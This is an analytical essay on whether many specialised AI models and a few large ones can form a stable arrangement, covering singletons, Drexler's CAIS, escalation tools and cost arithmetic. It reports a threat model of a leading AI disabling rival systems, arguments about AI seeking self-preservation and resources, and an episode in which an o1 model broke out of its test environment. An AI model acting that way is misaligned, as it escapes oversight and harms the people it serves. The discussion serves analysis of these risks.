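# Many specialised AI models and a few large ones: whether the arrangement can last

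## What the question is and what stability means

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text, computer code or instructions for other software. The smallest run on a laptop, while the largest need a data centre and cost more to use. In one picture of the long-run future, many cheap, specialised models do most of the work, and a few large ones take the problems that the small ones cannot solve. This arrangement may not last. It could shift towards one dominant system, or towards a world in which a great many owners have roughly equal capability.

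A hospital run on these lines might use one small model to turn doctors' dictation into notes, another to assign billing codes, and a third to compare each new prescription with the patient's other drugs. Each would run on a computer in the hospital and do the same narrow job thousands of times a week. If a patient arrived with a fever, a rash and failing kidneys that fit no common disease, the hospital's software would send the file to a large model run by an outside company, which would return a list of rare conditions to test for. The hospital would pay far more for that answer than for a billing code. Passing a problem to a larger model like this is called escalation.

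Some engineers already recommend building software like this. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, proposes small models as the default for most AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks in steps. It keeps large models for the hardest cases, such as making safety-critical judgements or synthesising very long documents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, goes further and argues that cost makes the shift inevitable. It estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and arithmetic than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

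Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. A developer pays for training once per model, but every question adds an inference cost, which rises with the number of parameters used in the calculation. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

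Small models can also learn from large ones. The NVIDIA paper proposes recording an agent's requests to its large model, removing private data, grouping the requests into recurring tasks, and training a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples of one task. Training a small model to imitate a large model's answers is called distillation. A hospital that asks a large model about unusual rashes could save the replies and, once it has enough, train a small model to answer instead. A rival developer could do the same on a larger scale. By selling a large model's answers, its owner therefore helps both customers and competitors rely on it less.

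The NVIDIA paper concedes that idle time weakens the cost argument for small models. A company with thousands of customers can keep one general model busy around the clock, while a hospital's prescription checker sits idle at night, when its hardware and the people who look after it still cost money. The paper leaves the matter open, though it expects falling set-up costs and better scheduling software to favour small models.

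The paper gives a more confident answer to another objection, that a large model will beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow. It argues that developers can tune a small model to its task and break complex problems into simple steps. This is persuasive for billing codes but less so for diagnosis, where the difficulty may lie in noticing that a case is not routine.

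### Two separate axes

If economies of scale prevail, the hospital might still use a dozen small models and one large one, but it would rent all of them from the same supplier. How work is divided among models is a separate question from how many independent parties own them. The work can be spread across many models or concentrated in a few, and either arrangement can have many owners or few.

| | One owner | Many independent owners |
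|---|---|---|
| **A general model does nearly everything** | One company's large model handles every request, from billing codes to diagnosis, and no rival comes close | Several companies each sell a large general model, and the hospital can switch between them |
| **Many models divide the work** | The hospital rents its small models and its large one from a single company | The hospital runs open-weight models on its own machines, buys its prescription checker from a specialist firm and consults any of several large models |

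When one supplier owns all the specialised models a hospital uses, it can raise every price, withdraw every model or change how all of them behave in an afternoon. People easily mistake this arrangement for variety because the hospital uses many models. Those models may not even differ much. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agents in a group may be copies of a single base model.

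The same paper, from Google DeepMind, describes a possible future in which general AI is a decentralised economy of agents. It argues that a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, costs too much for most tasks, so businesses settle for something cheaper that is good enough. This is a decent argument for many models, but it gives no reason to expect many owners. The NVIDIA paper makes a similar assumption when it predicts that cheap small models will democratise AI by letting more organisations build their own. That will happen only where those organisations hold the weights and can train them, rather than renting models that someone else controls.

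Open weights complicate the ownership axis because control over existing models can be widely spread while the ability to make new ones stays with a few developers. A hospital that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the developer does next, but still depends on some developer for a better one.

### Singletons and multipolar scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named the far end of the ownership axis. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. The hospital's small models and the large model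 they consult could therefore all keep operating under a singleton.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts a singleton with a multipolar scenario. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. This scenario is harder to analyse than a singleton because it also requires knowing how the agents would interact.

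Capability is centralised when one party, or a very small group acting together, holds the most capable systems. That party need not be a singleton, since a company in that position might still pay its taxes and obey the courts. Capability is multipolar when several independent parties hold comparable systems and none can dictate to the rest. Capability split among three equally strong, competing companies is multipolar, but it becomes centralised if they start deciding together what to build and whom to supply, even if their models stay the same.

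Multipolar worlds also vary a good deal. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a "fully diluted" world of almost countless systems. Game theory can model the oligopoly move by move, but the diluted world calls for the tools that economists and biologists use to study large populations.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One argument for this is that human organisation has grown from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. This is weak evidence because, although the units have grown larger, they have never merged into one. The other argument is that a technological breakthrough might give somebody a decisive lead, which is a claim about AI research and needs separate evidence. The economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the best-known defender of the opposite view,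 that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

A singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers cannot. But if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no neighbouring state to flee to or learn from.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many powers. They ask us to suppose that each new superintelligent system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. With a single system, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome. With a large population, about a tenth of the systems will share those values, which may be enough to give humanity bargaining power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent war among the systems could spoil this. The arithmetic also holds only if the systems' values vary independently. If they are all copies of one base model, they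 will probably share its values, good or bad, and most of the advantage disappears.

### What counts as stable

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether many great powers or few make for a stable world, but their definitions of stability do not transfer well to AI. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines a stable system as one likely to keep its essential characteristics, with no nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. A singleton is unstable under this definition, however long it lasts. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever, and a definition of stability should leave that possibility open to argument.

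*Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) reports that game theorists have used a stricter test, which counts a system as stable when every participant survives. That is too strict for an industry in which firms come and go, because the arrangement can last even if some of them fail. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) observes that China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its AI companies stumbled badly.

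A configuration is the way capability is divided among models and among the parties that own them. It is stable if no party able to change it would gain by doing so, and if it survives ordinary shocks such as a bankruptcy, a jump in chip prices, a new law or the theft of a model's weights. A leading developer or a large government may be able to change the configuration, whereas a hospital that switches suppliers leaves it much as it was.

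An arrangement can meet one half of this definition and fail the other. Suppose the company with the large model earns more by answering hospitals' questions than it would by opening clinics, and nobody else with power wants a change either. The arrangement could still end if a thief posted the model's weights online, because the company would have nothing scarce left to sell. Stability also doesn't make an arrangement good, since a bad singleton can be stable.

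Whether a configuration is stable depends on what concentrates capability, what spreads it, and who would gain by leaving the arrangement. In the hospital scenario, the cost of training large models and economies of scale in inference concentrate capability, while open weights and distillation spread it. The owner of the large model may have the most to gain by leaving, as it could stop selling answers and keep the model for its own use.

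Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an extreme form of leaving, in which the leading AI system tries to disable its rivals for good. The leader needs a time *A* to prepare its attack. The follower starts later, by a lag *L*, and then needs a time *D* to prepare a defence. Both take equally long to reach the point where they can do either, so that period drops out of the comparison, and the leader ends up alone if

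*A* < *L* + *D*.

With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain in the model. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the model assumes that the leader wants to attack. The model shows why the length of a lead matters, and that a short lead does not protect against attack when attack is quicker than defence. It also links stability to the ownership axis, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as the number of competing projects grows.

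### The position in December 2026

Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. Gul contrasts this with China, where dozens of firms maintain their own models, among them the food-delivery company Meituan. The electronics maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its users shop around, so the figure probably overstates Xiaomi's share of all AI use. Still, it is evidence against the idea that only a few firms can build a model that customers want.

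The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available proprietary models. A hospital with enough hardware could therefore download a model roughly as capable as the best on sale at the start of September.

The leaders also have stronger models that they have not released. In October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results from an internal model. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot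 work out how far the private models are ahead of the public ones.

Both companies made such discoveries separately, which is some evidence that neither is far ahead of the other and points towards a multipolar frontier. They then announced the discoveries together, after consulting the government on what to disclose and when. This is a small example of leaders acting as a group.

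## Drexler's proposal: general ability from many separate services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest argument that many separate systems could do everything a single superintelligent machine could do. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before any company sold a general-purpose language model. He was arguing against a scenario then common among people who worried about AI, in which somebody builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. The AGI pursues its own goals, rewrites itself to become more intelligent, and soon nobody can control it. Drexler argued that there was no compelling practical reason to build such an agent, because separate services could deliver the same benefits with less difficulty and less danger.

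Drexler's proposal implies that an arrangement of many separate services would be stable. If a single open-ended agent offers nothing that services lack, no company or government gains by switching to it.

### How services add up to general ability

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. When a doctor dictates a note, a speech recogniser serves the program that formats the note, and that program serves the doctor. Neither program needs general ability. In Drexler's proposal, general ability comes from a further kind of service, which develops new services. If the hospital wanted something that no existing system could do, development services would interpret the request, ask questions about it and propose a design. They would then train and test the new system and monitor how it performs in use. A pool of services that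 could keep growing this way could eventually do any task, even though no single service could.

Drexler called his proposal comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at EA Global, he said that "comprehensive" has the same role in CAIS as "general" has in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people who use it "mean AGI agent".

The argument that such a pool could speed up its own growth is short. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, gets through it in six questions and answers. The report puts it roughly like this:

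1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, a bit at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

Nearly all of the argument depends on the first premise. Drexler treats it as a hypothesis, which is fair because anyone who expects an AGI has already accepted it. He adds that the improvement need not happen inside any one system. A program that searches for better training methods can pass its results to a program that trains translators, and neither has to rewrite itself. Each released version can be a fixed file, which developers test before anyone uses it.

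Drexler also had to explain why very capable services would not start to seek power. Bostrom had argued that, for a wide range of final goals, an agent would find it useful to protect itself and gather resources. Drexler replied that this applies only to goals that reach into the indefinite future. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. A more intelligent version would translate better, but it would still have no use for money or self-preservation. Many such systems also need not form one agent with one aim, since a client can ask one system for a plan and a rival system for objections.

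### A design job, step by step

Engineering design is a hard case for Drexler because a design system must model the world, make plans and talk to people, which are the abilities that worry people most. For example, a hospital might want a ventilator light enough to carry upstairs. Under Drexler's scheme, a conversational system turns the doctors' remarks and sketches into an informal description. A second system turns that description into a technical specification, with limits on weight, noise and price, and asks the doctors to clarify anything vague.

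Other systems then repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification, saving useful results in a shared library for later jobs. The best designs are screened and compared with competing designs before anyone builds them. Systems that develop the next generation of design tools later use experience from the wards.

No system in this chain has the task of improving itself or reshaping the world to suit a goal. Drexler points out that human engineers organise the work in much the same way, and that putting it all inside one agent would hide the steps without removing any. This is a good answer to the claim that a single agent would be simpler, but it leaves open how many models do the work. One large language model could hold the conversation, write the specification and propose the designs, leaving only the simulation to other software, without changing Drexler's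 diagram.

### Why he expected services to be efficient and safe

Unused abilities cost money, so Drexler argues that a developer who optimises a translation system for quality and low running costs will end up with one that cannot plan a car's route. He expects such optimisation to make systems safer as well as cheaper, because components optimised for one job will have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

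Drexler also thinks it helps to train systems separately. Training in organic chemistry adds little to a system's skill in customer relations, and vice versa, so developers can train a system for each in parallel and reuse the tested parts elsewhere. Several suppliers can answer the same question, and a client can use other systems to criticise their answers. Drexler thinks this could produce trustworthy results even from systems that nobody trusts individually, provided that the systems differ in knowledge, history and purpose.

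One of Drexler's efficiency arguments is hard to reconcile with competing suppliers. If *N* self-driving cars send their data to one place, the developer gathers experience *N* times as fast as it would from a single car, and each car bears only 1/*N* of the cost of training. By Drexler's figures, Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars with self-driving hardware a year. A rival with a tenth as many cars would gather experience a tenth as fast and pay ten times as much per car for the same training. Drexler uses the example to show that AI systems need not learn as individuals, as people do, but pooling data also gives the largest supplier of each service an advantage that grows with its sales.

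### Would agents outcompete tools?

The essayist Gwern Branwen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues against an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps, suggesting routes and leaving the choice to people. Branwen calls reliance on such tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who let their AI act will outcompete people who only take its advice.

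Part of the argument concerns speed. Amdahl's law implies that if a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer causes half the delay can at best double its speed, while a competitor with no overseer faces no such limit. Branwen adds that people can stop being useful as checks. In chess contests where humans teamed up with programs, the humans once contributed a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

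Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can work as a tool by declining to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool, and sometimes better. Acting also improves learning, because a system that chooses which examples to study, or how long to work on a problem, can learn more from less data.

Branwen shows that a system free to act should match or beat one that can only advise on the same task, and Drexler can accept much of this. His services include self-driving cars, which plainly act, and he expects people to hand over fast tactical decisions in missile guidance and financial trading. For long-term strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and that a machine able to make excellent decisions could instead offer a person excellent options. Drexler's arrangement is threatened only if one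 agent with every task and no stopping point would beat a thousand agents with one task each, and that does not follow from Branwen's argument.

Drexler himself gives the best reason to worry, which is that some people will want an agent that simply makes them money. He imagines a system with full internet access whose only objective is to increase the sum in certain accounts, and notes that it could profit by betting against a company's shares and then crashing a power grid. He also thinks somebody will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, and he looks to strong AI security services to contain the danger. So "no compelling value" cannot mean no value to anyone, and an arrangement that suits almost everybody can still break if one powerful party wants something else.

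Drexler describes the framework in his slides as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and in the report he recommends that developers deliberately stick to services. He believes they would lose no speed or efficiency by doing so, but the recommendation suggests he is not certain, since there would be little need for it if he were.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies have since built agents because their customers want them. It also recalls how OpenAI's o1 model, given a bounded task, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This weakens Drexler's expectation that narrow tasks will keep behaviour narrow, though it is only one episode and gives no sign that the model had a goal beyond the test.

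Drexler has since said that he does not dismiss such worries. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated". The reply is that anyone who can build safe systems out of tools can probably build dangerous agents by the same methods. Drexler had conceded a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that comprehensive services would lower the barriers to building AGI.

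In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before any single system does. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one goal-directed agent. If so, CAIS might describe the first stage of AI development well but misdescribe the later, dangerous stage. Drexler's report argues that services need not merge, but it doesn't show that they won't. He admits that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and calls for more study of how groups of services might come to behave like an agent. Until somebody does that work, Ngo's objection stands, and the services arrangement could come about but prove temporary.

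### One model that learns everything

Drexler's views on training have held up worst. He wrote that for the AI systems of the day, "generality is a challenge, not a default". He doubted that developers would gain much by training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, and pointed out that skills were hard to carry over even between similar games. He thought it "implausible" that one system trained by trial and error would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

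Developers then trained large language models on text of almost every kind, and found that the same network could write code, translate and discuss chemistry. People call such a network a foundation model because developers train it once on broad data, then adapt it to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post from more than four years after the report, criticises Drexler for neglecting these models and for leaving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. One commenter on the post saw a trend towards "one huge system that acts as a unified entity".

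Drexler's own report contained early evidence for his critics. Google had trained a single network to translate 12 language pairs. The network had no more parameters than Google's model for one pair, yet its translations were reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair models. Later multilingual models did better than the earlier single-pair ones. Drexler used this work to show that a system with broad knowledge can still do a narrow job, but he did not draw the lesson that learning many languages together might work better than learning each one separately.

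He also described a larger translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of its thousands of "expert" networks. The experts came to specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. Drexler rightly took this as evidence that intelligent systems naturally divide labour. But Google trained all the experts together, inside one model. Labour can therefore be divided very finely within a model that has a single owner, where no rival can compete to supply one of the parts.

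Drexler wrote about adapting existing networks to new tasks and sharing trained components between fields, so it is a little unfair to criticise him for expecting every model to start from scratch. He did wrongly expect developers to assemble broad ability from narrower parts. They instead built broad models first and now use them to train narrow ones.

Drexler has since applied his framework to large language models. He still holds that flexible systems of services could have general intelligence, and he suggests expanding the concept of superintelligence to include combinations of AI systems. This position is easier to defend than his 2019 argument because it concerns what people could build rather than what competition will lead them to build.

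### The forecast in 2026

Drexler was wrong about the order of events, because broad models arrived before anything like a comprehensive set of narrow ones. This shows that the benefits of shared training drew capability into fewer models than he expected. Capability could still remain spread across different models and owners, and several US and Chinese companies now have broad models of their own.

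Drexler was more accurate about how people would use AI. Developers sell access to their models as a service, and customers' programs call those models much as Drexler's services call one another. On OpenRouter, a customer can choose among many suppliers. For now, the owners of large models evidently find it worthwhile to sell answers, though nothing in Drexler's proposal rules out their keeping the models for themselves.

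Drexler also expected developers to run the same software many times for different purposes. Companies do run one model as many separate instances, each with its own instructions and usually a task that ends. A system can therefore have general ability without being a single, continuous agent, as Drexler argued. But whoever sets up the job largely determines the limits on an instance. A customer can use a model to check one prescription, then give the same model an open-ended goal and run it for as long as they can pay for it. Instances of one model also lack much of the diversity that Drexler's system of checks depends on.

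Drexler made no firm forecast about ownership. He thought automated AI research was compatible with either scattered or centralised development, but warned that if progress accelerated steeply and depended on proprietary tools, wide gaps could open between competitors and leave the strongest capabilities with one leader.

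## Anthropic's advisor tool: a small model that consults a large one

On 9 April 2026 Anthropic began selling its advisor tool, a working version of escalation that pairs a cheap model, called the executor, with a more capable one, called the advisor. The executor does the job and consults the advisor when it gets stuck. In its launch announcement, *The advisor strategy* (2026), Anthropic promised results close to those of Opus, a large model, at close to the price of Sonnet, a mid-sized one. Anthropic also sells a smaller model, Haiku, and has since added a larger one, Fable.

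Anthropic's models are not specialised by subject, unlike Drexler's translators and speech recognisers, which each did one kind of work. *Claude models explained* describes Anthropic's model classes as differing mainly in how hard a problem they can handle, and recommends none of them for a particular field. The advisor tool is therefore evidence about a small general model consulting a larger one, but it provides little evidence about specialised models.

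### How a consultation works

Suppose a developer asks Sonnet to fix a fault in a hospital's appointment software. Sonnet reads files, runs tests and edits code, as it would on its own. Like web search, the advisor is a tool Sonnet can call. When Sonnet reaches a decision it cannot settle, it calls the advisor and its own output pauses.

According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor, Sonnet, decides when to call the advisor but passes it no input. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole transcript, including the developer's instructions, the results of every tool Sonnet has used and whatever Sonnet has written so far. The advisor replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It cannot open files or run tests, and it writes nothing for the end user. Sonnet reads the advice and continues the task, or continues without advice if the advisor is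 overloaded.

The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and companies charge by the token. The large model's higher rate applies to its reading, its reasoning and this short reply, while the small model writes everything else at its lower rate. Good advice can also save money by helping the small model avoid a few false starts.

Reading the transcript is a less obvious cost. With caching, companies store the processed form of a text that a model has already read, and charge much less when the same model needs it again. But *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) points out that each stored copy works for only one model, so the advisor must read the transcript from scratch, at its own rate, the first time the executor consults it.

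### Delegating downwards and routing beforehand

Many developers reverse this arrangement, so that the large model plans the job, divides it into parts and hands these to small models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 delegating to several copies of Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the combination reached 96 per cent of the score Fable 5 achieved alone, at 46 per cent of the cost. Web research suits this approach because the small models can read hundreds of pages and pass on only what matters. The large model directs the work, so the small models do not have to recognise when they need help, but it receives only the information they report.

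A router chooses a model before the work starts. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in 2025. According to Krohn in the podcast episode *Fable 5 as Advisor*, the router examined each message and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length. OpenAI trained it on signals such as users switching models by hand. A router does not rely on the small model's assessment of its own work, but it has to judge difficulty from the request alone. A bug that looks trivial in the request may turn out to involve the whole database. An executor can discover this partway through the work and consult the large model, but a router has to choose before anyone knows.

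OpenAI partly withdrew the router in December 2025. Users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans then got the fast model by default and had to select the slower one themselves.

### What Anthropic measured

In the best-known result from the launch, Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor on 300 programming problems from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Averaged over five attempts, Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher with the advisor than alone, or about eight more problems solved, and each task cost 11.9 per cent less.

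The two setups differed in more than the advisor, however. According to a footnote to the announcement, Sonnet alone ran with step-by-step thinking on, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with thinking off and with extra instructions for coding. Thinking uses tokens, so turning it off may explain part of the saving, and the instructions may explain part of the gain. Anthropic's figures do not separate these effects from the advisor's.

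The improvement for Haiku is larger and easier to interpret. Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7 per cent of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly on its own and 41.2 per cent with Opus advising it. Both runs had thinking off, and neither used the extra instructions. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29 per cent lower than Sonnet alone (which implies a score of about 58 per cent for Sonnet), but cost 85 per cent less per question.

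Those two percentages imply that a correct answer from the pair costs about a fifth as much as one from Sonnet. The pair costs 0.15 times as much as Sonnet and gets 0.71 times as many answers right, and 0.15/0.71 is about 0.21.

The pair is cheaper than Sonnet but gets more questions wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the pair answers about 412 correctly for the price of 150 Sonnet runs, and Sonnet answers about 580 correctly for the price of 1,000. Sonnet's extra 168 correct answers cost 850 runs, or about five runs each. Sonnet is the better buy for anyone who values a correct answer at more than the price of those five runs. Course slides from UT Austin make the general point that a cheap call saves nothing if its answer fails a quality check, because somebody then has to pay for the rework.

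A customer who can recognise wrong answers could do better by giving all 1,000 questions to the pair and sending the 588 it gets wrong to Sonnet. This would cost as much as 738 Sonnet runs and produce at least as many correct answers as using Sonnet throughout, if Sonnet does as well on those 588 questions as it did the first time. Recognising wrong answers may be realistic for code with a good set of tests, but it is much harder for a research question whose answer nobody knows.

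The trade-off is less favourable with newer models. Krohn reports Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 on 482 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test. Sonnet alone solved just over 75 per cent, at 75 cents a task. With Fable advising about once per task, it solved 84 per cent, at 1.40 dollars a task. Fable alone solved about 92 per cent. According to The Decoder, the pair cost 63 per cent as much as Fable alone, which implies that Fable cost about 2.20 dollars a task.

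Here the advisor almost doubled the bill. Each solved task cost about $1.00 with Sonnet, $1.67 with the pair and $2.40 with Fable. The pair is a sensible middle option for a customer who needs more than Sonnet can do and cannot afford Fable. But this result does not match April's claim of better work for less money.

### Knowing when to ask

All of this assumes that the executor asks for help at the right time. An Anthropic engineer's test suggests that it often does not. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) describes an agent built to settle claims for an invented car insurer. The agent looked up each claim, the policy and any signs of fraud, then had to approve the claim, deny it, send it to a supervisor or refer it to the fraud unit. Lehrburger ran ten claims through each set-up twice. The "effort" setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

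| Set-up | Correct out of ten, in each trial | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone, low effort | 10 and 10 | about 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5 alone, medium effort | 10 and 10 | about 5 cents |
| Sonnet 5 alone, low effort | 9 and 8 | about 5 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 advising | 8 and 8 | 7.5 and 5 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 and 4 | about 2 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 advising | 9 and 7 | 12.7 and 9.5 cents |
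| Haiku 4.5 gathers facts, Sonnet 5 decides | 9 and 9 | about 2 cents |

Sonnet working alone at medium effort was more accurate than both advisor pairings and cost no more than either. In one trial, Haiku with its advisor cost more than Opus doing the whole job at low effort. Twenty claims per set-up is very little evidence, and Lehrburger recommends about fifty cases and at least five trials before making a business decision. Still, the small models were correct on the claims where they consulted Opus, and their mistakes were on borderline cases that they decided without asking. Lehrburger concludes that expecting a small model to recognise hard cases "demands the very judgment it's missing".

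To remedy this, Lehrburger proposes a simple outside signal, such as a rule that sends every claim above a certain sum to the advisor. This would work well for an insurer, which already knows that large payouts and middling fraud scores deserve attention. A hospital could do the same with a list of dangerous drugs. Such a rule is harder to write for diagnosis.

Delegating from Sonnet down to Haiku failed in a different way. Haiku collected the facts about each claim, and Sonnet decided the claim using a condensed version of the insurer's manual. Sonnet denied the same valid claim both times. Haiku had reported that the unauthorised driver was the policyholder's son and lived at home, but the condensed manual left out the exception that covered him, so Sonnet could not request details of it.

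Anthropic's documentation also shows that it is hard to get the timing of consultations right. Executors consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks, so the company supplies instructions that produce two or three consultations per task. A reminder to consult the advisor raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. Another set of instructions improved Haiku's coding score by about 7.5 points but lowered its web research score by about 4. This set requires a consultation before the first change to any file, which it describes as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment", so the small model does not decide whether to ask at this important point.

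### An economist's model of asking for help

Human organisations have the same problem, and economists have a standard model of it. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano considers a firm whose workers meet problems of varying difficulty. Learning to solve rare problems is expensive, so teaching everyone to solve them would be wasteful. Workers instead learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to an expert.

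Let *z* stand for how much a worker knows, and *F*(*z*) for the share of problems that a worker with this knowledge can solve. Each worker meets one problem per unit of time, and so passes on a share 1 − *F*(*z*). Each question takes *h* units of the expert's time. With *n* workers, the expert spends *hn*(1 − *F*(*z*)) units answering questions. The expert has one unit to spend, which gives

*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *F*(*z*))).

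If workers solve 90 per cent of their problems and each question takes a tenth of a unit of an expert's time, one expert can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.10), or 100, workers. If the workers improve to 98 per cent, the same expert can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.02), or 500. This modest improvement means that the firm needs only a fifth as many experts, and that five times as many workers depend on each one.

Garicano's workers always know when they have failed, but Lehrburger's small models did not always know, and the formula can mislead in such cases. Suppose workers solve 90 per cent of their problems but notice only half of their failures. They then pass on only 5 per cent of problems, so one expert seems able to serve 200 workers instead of 100, but another 5 per cent of jobs go out wrong and unchecked. A low rate of escalation may mean that the small model is good or that it is overconfident, and the bill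 doesn't show which.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs brought AI into this framework in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, computing power creates AI agents that can work alongside people or advise them. When the agents can work on their own, fairly weak ones take over routine jobs and people move to harder problems, while very capable ones become the experts and people move to routine work. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, but the economy produces less in total than it would if the AI could also work on its own.

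Their AI agents all have the same knowledge, so none has any reason to consult another. Two tiers of AI therefore need a different justification, and Garicano's does not quite fit. A firm has few experts because each one takes years to train, but a company that has trained one large model can run as many copies as its computers allow. The only reason to have a small model handle the work first is that the large one costs more to run, and that difference in cost can shrink.

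### How much of the computing the large model does

Because models can be copied, the useful quantity is the division of compute between the tiers, and not the number of workers per expert. Let one run of the small model cost 1. If it escalates a share *q* of its tasks, and each consultation costs as much as *k* small-model runs, the average task costs 1 + *qk*. The large model's share of the total is

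*qk*/(1 + *qk*).

With *k* = 5, escalating 10 per cent of tasks gives the large model 0.5/1.5, or 33 per cent, of the compute. Escalating 2 per cent gives it 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent. These shares cover only inference, not training or research.

In measured use, the executor consulted the advisor much more often than in either example. On one of Anthropic's web-research workloads, it did so in 86 per cent of cases without any reminder, and on SWE-bench Pro about once per task. There the advisor, Fable, added 65 cents to a 75-cent job, or about 46 per cent of the total if Sonnet's own costs stayed the same. The software developer Schmalbach found a similar share in a single small run, where Opus accounted for 33 cents of a 69-cent bill. In Lehrburger's test, adding Opus to Haiku raised the average cost from about 2 cents to 11, so the advisor accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total.

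Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, because a company may earn a larger profit on one model than on another. Benchmarks also consist mostly of hard problems, and assigning a hospital's billing codes would require far fewer consultations. Even so, the large model seems to be more than an occasional extra, since it accounts for about half of the spending on difficult work, and sometimes much more.

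### When two tiers become one

Adding mistakes to the same arithmetic shows when a customer should stop using two models. Let *K* be the cost of having the large model do the whole task, measured in small-model runs. Let *d* be the extra share of tasks that the pair gets wrong, and *e* the cost of each such mistake. Using the pair is worthwhile only if

1 + *qk* + *de* < *K*.

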